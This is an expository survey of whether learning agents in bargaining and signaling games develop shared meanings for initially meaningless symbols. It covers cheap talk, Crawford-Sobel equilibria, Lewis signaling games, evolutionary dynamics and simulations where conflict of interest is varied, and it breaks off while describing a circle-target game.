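# Whether bargaining agents give shared meanings to symbols that start with none

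## The question and the ideas it rests on

Two agents have to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knows what one pepper, one cherry and one strawberry are worth to it, but not what they are worth to the other. They take turns choosing a division to propose until one accepts the other's latest proposal. If time runs out first, both get nothing. On each turn an agent may also send a short string of symbols, such as 3 3 3 or 6 4 7. These symbols mean nothing at the start, because nobody has told either agent that 3 stands for peppers, "I want more" or anything else.

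The question is whether agents in this position come to use the symbols with a stable, shared meaning. It belongs to the study of emergent language, which Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) define in *Emergent Language* as communication that develops among artificial agents through interaction, without anyone programming it in advance. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on the fruit game and reported that the agents did not use the symbols when each earned only its own share.

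Earlier work had mostly used an easier task, a guessing game with a shared reward. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe a typical version in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. A sender sees two photographs, perhaps of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol. A receiver sees the same photographs in random order, without the mark, and picks one. If the pick is right, both agents get the reward, so the sender has nothing to gain from a vague or misleading symbol.

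In bargaining, the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict, as one round printed by Cao and colleagues shows. The pool holds four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Each pepper is worth 1 point to agent A and 7 to agent B, each cherry is worth 7 to A and 0 to B, and the strawberry is worth 9 to A and 10 to B. Both agents gain if they discover that the peppers should go to B and the cherries to A. That split gives them 72 or 73 points between them, depending on who takes the strawberry, while the reverse gives them 13 or 14. Who takes the strawberry barely affects the total, but it changes A's own result by 9 points and B's by 10. So A gains if B learns that they can both benefit from trading peppers for cherries, but A may also gain by hiding how little it values the peppers, since it could then pretend to concede them in return for the strawberry. The agents would have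 to use the same symbols both to share information honestly and to bargain where honesty could put them at a disadvantage.

A second difficulty, more for the researcher than for the agents, is that a good deal is weak evidence of communication. In the guessing game, agents can keep picking the right photograph only if they have some sort of code. Bargaining agents can do tolerably well without one, for example by always asking for whatever they value.

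Peters and colleagues, who reviewed 181 publications, treat the level of cooperation as a defining feature of such experiments. They suggest that meaningful communication might arise between cooperating agents but not between full opponents, and that agents might need a partly competitive setting to learn to detect lies. This conjecture explains the interest in the fruit game, which mixes cooperation and competition.

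### Cheap talk and the two kinds of channel

Economists call messages like the symbol strings cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell (1987) had already used these three conditions in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, in an analysis meant to cover some kinds of bargaining too. In the fruit game, sending a string does not change anyone's reward or commit the sender to any proposal, and the other agent cannot check the string against the sender's values. Cheap talk differs from signaling, in which a message is credible because it is costly (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026).

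Cheap talk can still affect outcomes. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a firm, Rayco, that wants to put an applicant named Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally would also be happier in the job that suits her, so Rayco has good reason to believe her when she says what her ability is. Her statement has no direct effect on either side's payoff and commits neither of them to anything, but it decides the outcome because Rayco acts on it.

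Unlike the agents in the fruit game, Sally and Rayco share a language. Farrell and Rabin observe that Sally could also say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low. If Rayco understood the code, this would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by departing from it alone. It would also be an equilibrium for Sally to make noises unrelated to her ability and for Rayco to ignore them, which game theorists call babbling. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd as a prediction about Sally, since people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether to believe them. Under what they call the rich-language assumption, talk may fail because the listener disbelieves it, but not because the listener cannot understand it. Two agents with new symbols have no usual meanings to start from, so their talk can fail for either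 reason. In both cases an outside observer will see much the same thing, a channel that nobody uses.

Agents can therefore communicate over two kinds of channel. In a pre-grounded channel, the rules of the game fix what each message means. In the fruit game, for example, the proposal "three peppers, four cherries and no strawberry for me" has a definite meaning from the first move, because the rules divide the goods that way if the other side accepts. An ungrounded channel carries arbitrary symbols that have no meaning at the start.

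Whether a message is binding is separate from whether it has a meaning. A promise in plain English has a meaning but isn't binding, while a proposal in the fruit game has a meaning and is binding. Cao and colleagues compare a channel that is meaningful and binding with one that is neither, so either property could explain a difference between the two in their results.

### Whose reward counts

Researchers also vary the agents' rewards. A self-interested agent's reward is the value of its own share, while a prosocial agent's is the total value of both shares. Cao and colleagues treat both as cases of one formula, in which an agent's reward is α times the value of its own share plus β times the value of the other's. The self-interested agent has α = 1 and β = 0, and the prosocial agent has α = β = 1.

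In the round above, a self-interested A should try to get the strawberry, since it then scores 44 instead of 35. A prosocial A should let it go, because the total is 73 when B has it and 72 otherwise. Two prosocial agents have no reason to conceal anything from each other, so their incentives are the same as in the guessing game, though they have more to guess. "Self-interested" and "prosocial" describe how the experimenter calculates the reward and imply nothing about an agent's character.

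### Convention

If agents settle on a code, it will be arbitrary. Using 3 for peppers and 6 for cherries works as well as the reverse. Philosophers call such arrangements conventions, and most start from David Lewis's 1969 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes Lewis's idea as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. In its simplest example, two people want to dine together and do not care whether they meet at Luigi's or at Fabio's. If they have always met at Luigi's, each has a reason to go there again just because the other will.

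Lewis's full definition of a convention is demanding. Everyone in the group conforms to the regularity and expects the others to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. If all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last person conform too, and they would have the same preference about some rival regularity if people followed that one instead. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

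Two of Lewis's conditions for a convention fit bargaining networks badly. One is common knowledge, which is a lot to ascribe to a small network, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ken Binmore and Richard Moore attack this condition. It also reports that Tyler Burge thought people could follow a convention without knowing that any alternative existed. His example is an isolated society whose words are conventional even though its religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. The condition about similar preferences is more awkward, because two self-interested agents may be indifferent between codes and still disagree about how much either should reveal in any code.

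The core of Lewis's idea still applies to bargaining agents, for whom a convention is one of several equally good ways of pairing symbols with meanings, which each agent keeps to because the other does. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view, but loosens it in a different way, arguing that a single person can have conventions because past and future selves also need to coordinate. This has some bearing on stability, since an agent whose use of a symbol drifts from week to week is failing to coordinate with its past self, even before its use differs from another agent's.

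### Four things called grounding

Researchers call a symbol or a channel "grounded" when something gives it meaning, but they disagree about what does so. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five notions of grounding in the literature on meaning in minds and machines, and complain that writers often conflate them. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) finds a similar split between language technology, where grounding means linking concepts to a context such as a database or an image, and cognitive science, where it means building mutual understanding. Four uses of the term matter for bargaining agents.

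Messages in the proposal channel have meaning before anyone plays because the rules determine what each proposal would do if accepted. The agents still have to learn which proposals are good.

*Meaning acquired through use.* Suppose that after long training, agent B sends 6 mostly when it values peppers highly, and agent A responds to a 6 by leaving more peppers to B. The symbol now depends reliably on a fact about the game, and A uses it accordingly. Cao and colleagues mean this when they ask whether agents can "establish a common ground for the symbols". The phrase is unfortunate because "common ground" has an older, different meaning in psychology.

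*Symbols tied to perception.* In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, as opposed to the people who read its output. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more characters and never to a thing in the world. Harnad suggests connecting elementary symbols to sensory representations. The symbol "horse" would be connected to analog copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and to learned detectors that keep only the features that distinguish horses from everything else. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this ties one representation to another without explaining how the sensory representations are connected to the world.

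The fruit game does not address this dispute, because its agents receive only lists of numbers. "Pepper" is the experimenter's name for the first position in the list. If a symbol came to stand for a high number in that position, it would have acquired a meaning through use, but Harnad's question about it would remain open.

*Common ground between speakers.* In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" for the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. In a recorded exchange they cite, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and then she says no. Clark and Brennan point out that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question just by uttering it. A contribution to a conversation needs a presentation and then an acceptance, in which the partner gives evidence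 of having understood. The two continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a standard that Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

Here the words already have meanings, and the speakers must establish that they both take them the same way on this occasion. The two problems overlap because people can connect the same expression to the world in different ways and then have to work out a joint usage, as Coelho Mollo and Millière remark. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which adopts Clark and Brennan's sense, describes experiments from the 1960s in which pairs of people described unfamiliar patterns over the telephone. Each pair developed its own ways of referring to the patterns, and communication became more efficient as those expressions entered the common ground.

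For agents that start with meaningless symbols, the question is whether those symbols acquire meaning through use. Language models already know English, so for them the question is mostly whether they can establish common ground. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) examines how negotiating language models fail to do this and how they repair those failures. The agents can exchange messages in ordinary words, by default up to five exchanges a round, before one of them commits to a purchase.

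### Learning from reward alone

Most artificial agents that start with symbols that have no meaning learn by reinforcement learning, in which the main teaching signal is a reward for success or failure. No one shows the agent a correct message. The agent is a neural network that takes in what it can see (in the fruit game, the pool, its own values and whatever the other agent last sent) and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Early in training these probabilities are close to arbitrary, so the agent sends random strings and makes random proposals.

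After each batch of games the training procedure adjusts the network. The rule that Cao and colleagues use, REINFORCE, can be put in a line:

change in the network ∝ (reward − recent average reward) × (direction that makes the chosen actions more likely)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the recent average is 0.5, and a game ends with 0.6. Everything the agent did in that game then becomes slightly more probable in similar circumstances, including the strings it sent, the proposals it made and its decision to accept. If the game had ended with 0.3, all of these would have become less probable. Because the rule doesn't identify which actions affected the reward, it takes a great many games to separate the useful actions from those that merely occurred alongside them. Cao and colleagues also add a small bonus for varied choices, so that an agent does not settle on one habit before trying others.

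Lazaridou and Baroni stress that each agent in such a setup treats the other as part of its environment and has no access to its internal state. This makes it hard for them to start communicating. While B's strings are random, A gains no reward by using them, so training pushes A toward ignoring them. B then gets the same reward whatever string it sends, so training doesn't push it toward sending informative ones. A chance correlation has to appear and raise reward often enough for both networks to change together. A shared reward makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a channel is still unused at the end of training, the reason may be that honest communication could not have raised reward in that game, or that it could have but the agents never learned to do it.

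### Three questions in one

"Do the agents communicate?" turns out to be too coarse a question for the experiments. It splits into three.

B is sending information if an outsider who knew only B's strings could predict B's value for peppers better than chance. Researchers call this positive signaling.

A is responding to B's message if replacing B's string with a different one would change A's proposal. This is called positive listening. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that an informative message does not guarantee positive listening, since the receiver can ignore it.

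A symbol may have a meaning that is not stable or not shared. A 6 might be about peppers on the first turn and cherries on the fifth, or its meaning might change with a new partner. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that used different codes for the same content depending on their role in the game. A code may also work in only one direction, so that A learns about B's peppers from B's 6 but B learns nothing from a 6 sent by A.

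## What game theory allows when words have no fixed meaning

### Codes between agents with the same goal

David Lewis's 1969 book on convention also contains the simplest model of how a symbol could come to mean something. In a Lewis signaling game, a random draw picks one of several states, and only the sender sees which. The sender sends one of several signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both agents score 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

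With three states, three signals and three acts, the sender has 27 possible rules for turning states into signals, and the receiver has 27 for turning signals into acts. Of the 729 pairs of rules, only six succeed every time. In these six, which Lewis called signaling systems, the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds with the right act. All six have the same payoff, so a game theorist can describe a perfect code but has no grounds for predicting whether signal 1 will stand for the first, second or third state.

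The agents may also babble, meaning that the sender picks signals at random and the receiver always chooses the same act. They then succeed a third of the time. Farrell and Rabin point out that every game of this kind has a babbling equilibrium, whatever the agents' interests.

Going further requires an account of how the agents arrive at their rules. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, argues that evolutionary models explain the emergence of simple communication better than models of rational choice do. The standard evolutionary model is the replicator dynamics. Individuals in a large population follow different fixed rules and meet in random pairs, without needing to reason about each other. Rules that score above the population's average become more common in the next generation, and those that score below it become rarer.

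With two equally likely states, this process leads almost every starting population to a signaling system, as Skyrms (2010) explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. Babbling is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. A few signalers can spread among babblers because they do as well against babblers as babblers do against each other, and better against other signalers.

This breaks down when one state is much more likely than the other. If the first state comes up 90 percent of the time, a receiver who always does the first act scores 0.9 without listening. A receiver who pays attention to signals scores 0.5 against senders whose signals are random, so that strategy doesn't spread. With a little random mutation, signaling still evolves as long as the more likely state has a probability below about 0.78. Bargaining agents can also manage without a code, so they may face a similar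 obstacle.

With three states, the pair can also fail to reach a signaling system even if all three are equally likely. The sender may use one signal for both the first and second states, and use the other two signals interchangeably for the third. The pair then succeeds two times in three. In simulations of the replicator dynamics that Skyrms cites, 4.7 percent of runs ended this way and the rest reached a signaling system. When the simulations included mutation, at a rate of 1 percent or 0.1 percent, every run reached a signaling system. Skyrms writes "I was wrong" here about his 1996 claim that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty".

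### How much conflict a code can survive

Lewis's agents have no reason to mislead each other. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the sender one. In the standard worked case, the state is a number x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees x and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. Their payoffs are:

receiver: −(y − x)²

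sender: −(y − x − b)²

The receiver wants y to equal x, while the sender wants it to equal x + b. Both agents know b, which measures their conflict of interest. Farrell and Rabin give an informal version in which Sally's ability can take any value on a scale. Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her ability somewhat, because the pay is better, but not so much that she ends up in a job she cannot handle.

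Exact honesty can't be an equilibrium here. If the receiver took every report at face value, a sender who saw 0.50 would report 0.50 + b. If the receiver subtracted b to correct for this, the sender would add 2b. Talk can still convey information because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver distinguishes only a few messages, each covering a wide range, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to be worth making.

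To see how few messages are needed, suppose the sender reports only which of N intervals x lies in. Every x in an interval is equally likely, so the receiver's best reply is the interval's midpoint. If a sender whose x lies exactly on the cut between two intervals strictly preferred the message for one of them, senders just inside the other interval would prefer it too and would misreport. So the sender at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, which means its ideal point, x + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints.

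Let the interval to the left of the cut have length w and the one to the right have length w′. The left midpoint is w/2 below the cut and the right midpoint is w′/2 above it. The point halfway between them is therefore (w′ − w)/4 above the cut. Setting this equal to b gives

w′ = w + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If the first has length w, then N of them have a total length of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. The total has to be 1 and w has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if

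2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages, which is small enough, and 1.2 for four, which is too large, so the most informative equilibrium has three messages. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. The receiver answers the three messages with 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. A sender at the first cut would most like y to be 0.133 + 0.05, or 0.183. The reply to the low message is 0.117 below that and the reply to the middle message is 0.117 above it, so the sender is indifferent between the two messages, as required.

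The intervals get longer toward the top because the sender is always tempted to exaggerate upward, so a claim that x is high conveys less information than a claim that it is low. A receiver who hears only babble should choose 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.083. The three messages reduce this error to 0.016, and the sender's average payoff improves by the same amount. The same b also allows an equilibrium with two messages and one with a single message, which is babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain further assumptions, both agents would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages if they could choose before the sender sees x.

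Two messages require b to be below 1/4, and at 1/4 or above only babbling is possible. Three messages require b below 1/12, and ten require b below 1/180. A precise language therefore needs almost complete agreement, but a crude one is possible even when the conflict is fairly serious. The original proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, but Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a corrected proof that confirmed the theorem.

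Costless talk can therefore inform even when interests don't coincide, contrary to a common claim. Farrell and Rabin show why it can fail by changing the job example. Suppose the demanding job is better paid and nobody can easily monitor performance in it. Sally now wants that job whatever her ability, so she would claim high ability in either case and Rayco learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and Sally's claim fails this test. In the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), every type of sender, well-meaning or not, likewise wants the receiver to cooperate, so costless messages end in babbling however many rounds of talk the agents have.

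The fruit game seems to contain both sorts of claim. An agent would be tempted to say "I badly want the strawberry" whether or not it is true. Falsely saying "I would rather have cherries than peppers" is riskier, because a partner who believed it might hand over the wrong fruit, although an agent can still gain by feigning an interest in peppers.

### Talking before a sale

The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model acts on what it has learned. A bargaining partner can also use the information to demand better terms, so a buyer who admits to wanting something may pay more for it.

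This problem is worst when there is one good and one side sets the price. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (2026), Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser let a buyer and a seller exchange costless messages for any finite number of rounds before the seller posts a price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. Only the buyer knows how much they value the good, and only the seller knows what it costs to supply. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that with a single good, talk cannot improve either side's expected payoff.

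One of their examples shows how a code that would benefit both sides can fail. The good is worth $100 to the buyer with probability 0.05, $50 with probability 0.30 and $10 with probability 0.65. It costs the seller $40 with probability 0.40 and nothing otherwise. Without talk, the seller charges $50 whatever the cost. Suppose the buyer proposes to say A if the value is $100 or $10, and B if it is $50. After A, the seller would charge $100 if the cost is $40 and $10 if it is zero. After B, the seller would charge $50. If the buyer kept to this code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the good at $50 gains nothing by saying B and can expect to gain 0.6 × ($50 − $10) = $24 by saying A. Every buyer therefore says A, so the seller learns nothing from the message and ignores it.

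The theorem allows messages that carry information, as long as nobody profits from them. Suppose the good costs the seller $1 and is worth either $2 or nothing to the buyer. A buyer who values it at $2 says X, and one who doesn't want it says Y. The seller charges $2 after X and refuses to sell after Y. The message reveals the buyer's value and changes what the seller does, but both sides earn the same as they would have without it. Agents that learn from reward would have no incentive to develop such a code, and a researcher who found one could not infer that it benefited them.

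Talk plays a larger role under a different bargaining procedure, even with only one good. In Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (1989), a buyer and a seller say whether they are keen to trade before each names a price. A buyer who admits to being keen weakens its position on price but makes serious bargaining more likely. The second effect matters more to a buyer who would lose more if the deal failed.

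Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that admitting keenness leads to a certain sale at $50, while feigning indifference leads to a price of $40 but only a 60 percent chance of a sale. A buyer who values the good at $100 gains $50 by admitting it and 0.6 × $60 = $36 by feigning. A buyer who values it at $60 gains $10 by claiming to be keen and 0.6 × $20 = $12 by appearing indifferent. Both do best by telling the truth. (These numbers take the seller's responses as given. In a full equilibrium, the seller must also find it worthwhile to respond in this way.)

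Something like this happens in real markets. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than other items but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they would accept less for a quick sale. A seller in no hurry has little reason to copy them, because a round price would bring in lower offers.

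Talk also becomes useful once there are several goods. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a showroom with one car, either red or blue, that costs the dealer $30. The buyer doesn't know its color when the conversation begins. Half of all buyers are sticklers, who would pay $40 for a car in their preferred color and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their preferred color and $46 for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer charges $46, which only enthusiasts will pay. If the buyer first names a preferred color and the car matches it, the dealer earns more by charging $40 and selling to both kinds of buyer. Naming a color therefore raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from $0.50 to $2.

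The buyer's statement works because it reveals which car the buyer prefers without revealing how much the buyer would pay. But the incentive to be honest is weak. Suppose both colors are equally likely. An enthusiast who prefers red and says so gains $8 from a red car and nothing from a blue one. If the same enthusiast lies, the gains are $2 from a red car and $6 from a blue one. The average is $4 either way. Honesty is an equilibrium because lying is no better, but a buyer who had started to lie would have no incentive to return to telling the truth.

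Informative talk can also hurt the speaker. In another of their examples, a seller of two goods asks the buyer which one the buyer values more before posting prices. This raises the seller's expected profit from $335 to $339 and lowers the buyer's expected gain from $15 to $11. The buyer would prefer not to answer, but the seller can treat silence as an answer.

The fruit game has three kinds of fruit, so it resembles these examples more than the sale of a single good. But its agents take turns making proposals, and neither posts prices, so none of these results applies to it directly.

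### Meaningless signals and a divided cake

In all these sales the parties can say "red" or "keen" and know what the other means. Evolutionary models don't have to assume this. In 1990 the economist A. J. Robson described how a signal with no meaning could help a population escape a bad equilibrium. The stag hunt illustrates the idea, here with the payoffs from Demichelis and Weibull's *Language, Meaning and Games* (2008). Two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both settle for rabbits. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8.

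Robert Aumann had argued that promises are worthless in this game. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits still wants the other to go after the stag, since he then gets 8 instead of 7, so he would make the same promise as an honest hunter. Robson's mechanism doesn't need anyone to believe a promise. Suppose everyone hunts rabbits, and a few mutants start sending a signal that nobody else uses. When a mutant meets someone who doesn't send the signal, it hunts rabbits and gets 7 like everyone else. When it meets another mutant, both hunt the stag and get 9. The mutants do better on average, so they spread until the whole population hunts stags. Robson called the signal a secret handshake. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) compares it to the biologists' green-beard effect, in which carriers of a gene recognize each other and cooperate.

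The handshake depends on a signal that nobody is using. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) notes that if costless signals are limited in number and the existing population already sends all of them, the mutants can't stand out. The rest of the population might also learn to recognize the new signal and punish whoever sends it. Conflict of interest also weakens the general result. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (1995), Kim and Sobel found that only the efficient outcome is stable when players have none. In games with conflict, a wide range of payoffs can usually be stable.

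Dividing a cake is such a game. Skyrms's *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002) examines what happens when individuals exchange costless signals before making their demands. In a simplified cake game from *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), two individuals divide a resource of 10, and each demands 3, 5 or 7. Both get what they demanded if the total is no more than 10. Otherwise both do badly, which is taken here to mean that they get nothing.

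First consider the game without signals. In each generation, the share of the population making a given demand changes by this rule:

new share = old share × (payoff of that demand ÷ average payoff)

Suppose a third of the population makes each demand. Those who demand 3 always get it. Those who demand 5 succeed against two-thirds of the population and average 3.33, while those who demand 7 succeed against only one-third and average 2.33. The overall average is 2.89, so the share demanding 5 rises to 38 percent and the share demanding 7 falls to 27 percent. As demands for 7 become rarer, demanding 5 succeeds more often, and eventually everyone demands 5.

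A different starting population can lead to a different outcome. If 30 percent of agents demand 3, 10 percent demand 5 and 60 percent demand 7, those who demand 5 usually meet someone who demands 7, and they earn the least on average.

| Start (demand 3 / 5 / 7) | After three generations | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 31% / 54% / 15% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 43% / 6% / 51% | 43% / 0% / 57% |

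The second population gets stuck in a mix of greedy and modest individuals. Everyone in it averages 3, compared with 5 in the population that divides equally, because greedy individuals often clash with each other and two modest ones leave part of the resource unclaimed. The starting points that lead to a given final state are called its basin of attraction. In simulations of cake games without signals, about 60 percent of starting populations are in the equal split's basin, and most of the rest lead to an unequal mix.

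Signals can give a population a way out of the unequal mix. A rule now specifies which signal to send and what to demand in response to each signal the partner might send. With three meaningless signals and three possible demands, there are 81 such rules. Suppose the population is stuck in the unequal mix, and everyone sends signal 1 and ignores the signals they receive. A few newcomers then appear who send signal 2, demand 5 from anyone else who sends 2, and demand 7 from everyone else.

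Against established members, the newcomers get 7 from a modest one and nothing from a greedy one, which averages 3, the same as everyone else gets. They get 5 when they meet each other, so they do slightly better overall and begin to spread. The greedy members then earn less, because their demands always clash with a newcomer's. The modest members still get 3, but the newcomers now average more. Both old groups shrink until everyone sends signal 2 and demands 5.

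This doesn't work in reverse. In a population where everyone demands 5 and ignores signals, newcomers can get at most 5 from the established members. Each pair of newcomers has only 10 to share, so they can't average more than 5 among themselves either. They have no advantage that would let them spread, whatever signal they use.

While the newcomers are spreading, signal 2 is informative because they can use it to identify whom they can safely ask for an equal share. Once everyone sends it, it carries no information, but its earlier meaning determined where the population ended up.

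Signals can have this effect even when every signal is already in use. In a population with a random mix of rules, the senders of one signal will happen to be slightly greedier than the senders of another. Rules that exploit this difference do well for a while, and their success affects which rules survive, even if the difference later disappears. Skyrms found that such transient information caused large changes in the basins of attraction. He also found new equilibria, each containing a mixture of rules, in which the signals carry information permanently.

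This is a reason to examine artificial agents' messages during training as well as at the end. In the example, everyone in the final population sends the same signal, which conveys nothing, so a researcher who looked only at that population might wrongly conclude that signaling had never made a difference.

### Whether learners get there

Agents may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the three-message code at b = 1/20 requires the sender and receiver to draw the cuts in the same places, and the equations don't describe how two agents that start with random symbols would come to agree on them. Babbling is also an equilibrium, and agents that start with random symbols are already close to it.

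The replicator dynamics describes a path, but its setting differs from the fruit game's. In the usual simulations, every possible rule is present from the start, and the successful ones only have to multiply. The handshake is similar, since the newcomers already agree on what to do when they recognize each other. Two neural networks have to discover such rules by trial and error, each while the other is changing.

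Some researchers suppose that self-interested bargaining agents don't communicate because babbling is their only equilibrium. In the fruit game, this is hard to distinguish from a failure to learn, because nobody has a formula for how much the agents could communicate. Crawford and Sobel's game has such a formula, so researchers can set b, calculate the largest possible number of messages, and see how close learning agents come to it.

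## Simulated learners whose conflict of interest can be varied

Three groups of researchers have built games in which they can set how far a sender's and a receiver's interests conflict, and then let simulated agents learn or evolve. One agent sees a fact and sends a message, and the other acts on it. These are not bargaining games, because nobody makes an offer or divides anything. Their advantage is that the researchers know how much conflict there is, whereas in the fruit game it changes with every new pool and set of values.

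### Counting disagreements

In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) used a version of Lewis's game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, but gave the sender and the receiver separate payoffs, chosen at random. They measured common interest by comparing how the two ranked the acts in each state, ignoring the size of the payoffs. Each state has three pairs of acts, which makes nine pairs in all. Their measure, C, is the share of these pairs on which the sender and the receiver agree about which act is better.

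In one of their examples, act 1 in the first state gives the sender a reward of 5 and the receiver 0, act 2 gives them 6 and 5, and act 3 gives them 0 and 6. Both agents prefer act 2 to act 1, but they disagree about the other two pairs of acts. They agree on all three pairs in the second state and on one in the third, so C is 5/9, or 0.56.

C can take ten values, from 0 to 1. For each value, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith generated 1,500 random games. They ran each game from 1,000 random starting populations of senders and receivers, which changed by the replicator dynamics. At the end of each run they calculated the mutual information between states and acts, which is how much an observer who saw only the receiver's act would learn about the state. It is 0 bits if the acts are unrelated to the states and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if they reveal the state completely. The receiver knows about the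 state only through the signal, so any positive value means senders are sending information and receivers are using it.

The share of runs that ended with communication rose with each increase in C, from very few at C = 0 to a large majority at C = 1. Even at C = 1, 165 of the 1,500 games never produced communication. In all 165, a single act was best in every state, so signals could not help the receiver choose.

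Martínez and Godfrey-Smith counted anything above 0.001 bits as communication, so these shares measure how often a code appeared, not how much it conveyed. The amount conveyed is less closely related to common interest. In an earlier study of equilibria, *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) found that the largest amount of information at each level of C rose with C, but some games with high common interest had an equilibrium that carried only 0.03 bits.

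At C = 0 the two agents rank the acts in opposite orders in every state. Communication nevertheless lasted to the end in about ten thousand runs. (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith give the total as half a million, although 1,500 games with 1,000 starts each would make 1.5 million, so the share is either 2 percent or 0.7 percent.) None of these runs was approaching an equilibrium. Most had entered a cycle, as in the following game, where the sender's payoff comes first:

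| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 31, 7 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
| Act 2 | 5, 71 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |
| Act 3 | 17, 66 | 62, 23 | 28, 48 |

Nearly all senders use signal 2 in state 1 and signal 1 in state 3. In state 2, some use signal 1 and others use signal 2. Receivers always respond to signal 2 with act 3, but they vary between acts 1 and 2 when they get signal 1.

Suppose few senders use signal 1 in state 2. The signal then nearly always comes from state 3, so receivers answer it with act 2, which earns them 62 and the sender 15. But a sender in state 2 can now get 99 by sending signal 1, so more of them do. Receivers then switch to act 1, because in state 2 it earns them 95, while act 2 earns them only 1. Senders in state 2 now get nothing from signal 1, so they go back to signal 2, which earns them 62, and the cycle starts again.

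Martínez and Godfrey-Smith call this sequential exploitation. The information transferred stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits throughout the cycle. Part of the code is also constant. Nobody ever sends signal 1 in state 1, so a receiver who gets it can always rule that state out.

Other games at C = 0 appeared to behave chaotically. In one, the senders revealed the state perfectly about half the time, and this continued until at least time 60,000, sixty times the normal length of a run.

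These cases are less paradoxical than they sound, because C = 0 doesn't require total conflict. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez give an example in which one act pays both agents 5 and each of the other two pays 6 to one agent and 0 to the other. The agents rank the acts in exactly opposite orders, yet each would do nearly as well with the first act as with its favorite. The cases are also fragile, since no run at C = 0 ended with communication when Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added a mutation rate of 0.5 percent.

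### Targets on a circle

Neural networks do not start with a full set of rules, and Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, designed a game to test whether they could learn to communicate under conflict. (The same paper returns to the fruit game.)

The sender gets a target, a random angle on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver's target is b degrees further round, but the receiver sees only the symbol before it picks an angle. Each agent's loss is the distance in degrees between that angle and its own target. If b is 30 and the sender's target is at 100, the receiver's target is at 130, and a choice of 120 gives the sender a loss of 20 and the receiver a loss of 10.

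A receiver that learns nothing from the symbol can do no better than guess, so on average it lands 90 degrees from either target. Without communication, the two losses therefore add up to 180 on average for any value of b. At b = 0 the agents have the same target. At b = 180 their targets are on opposite sides of the circle and the losses always add up to 180, so whatever one agent gains the other loses.

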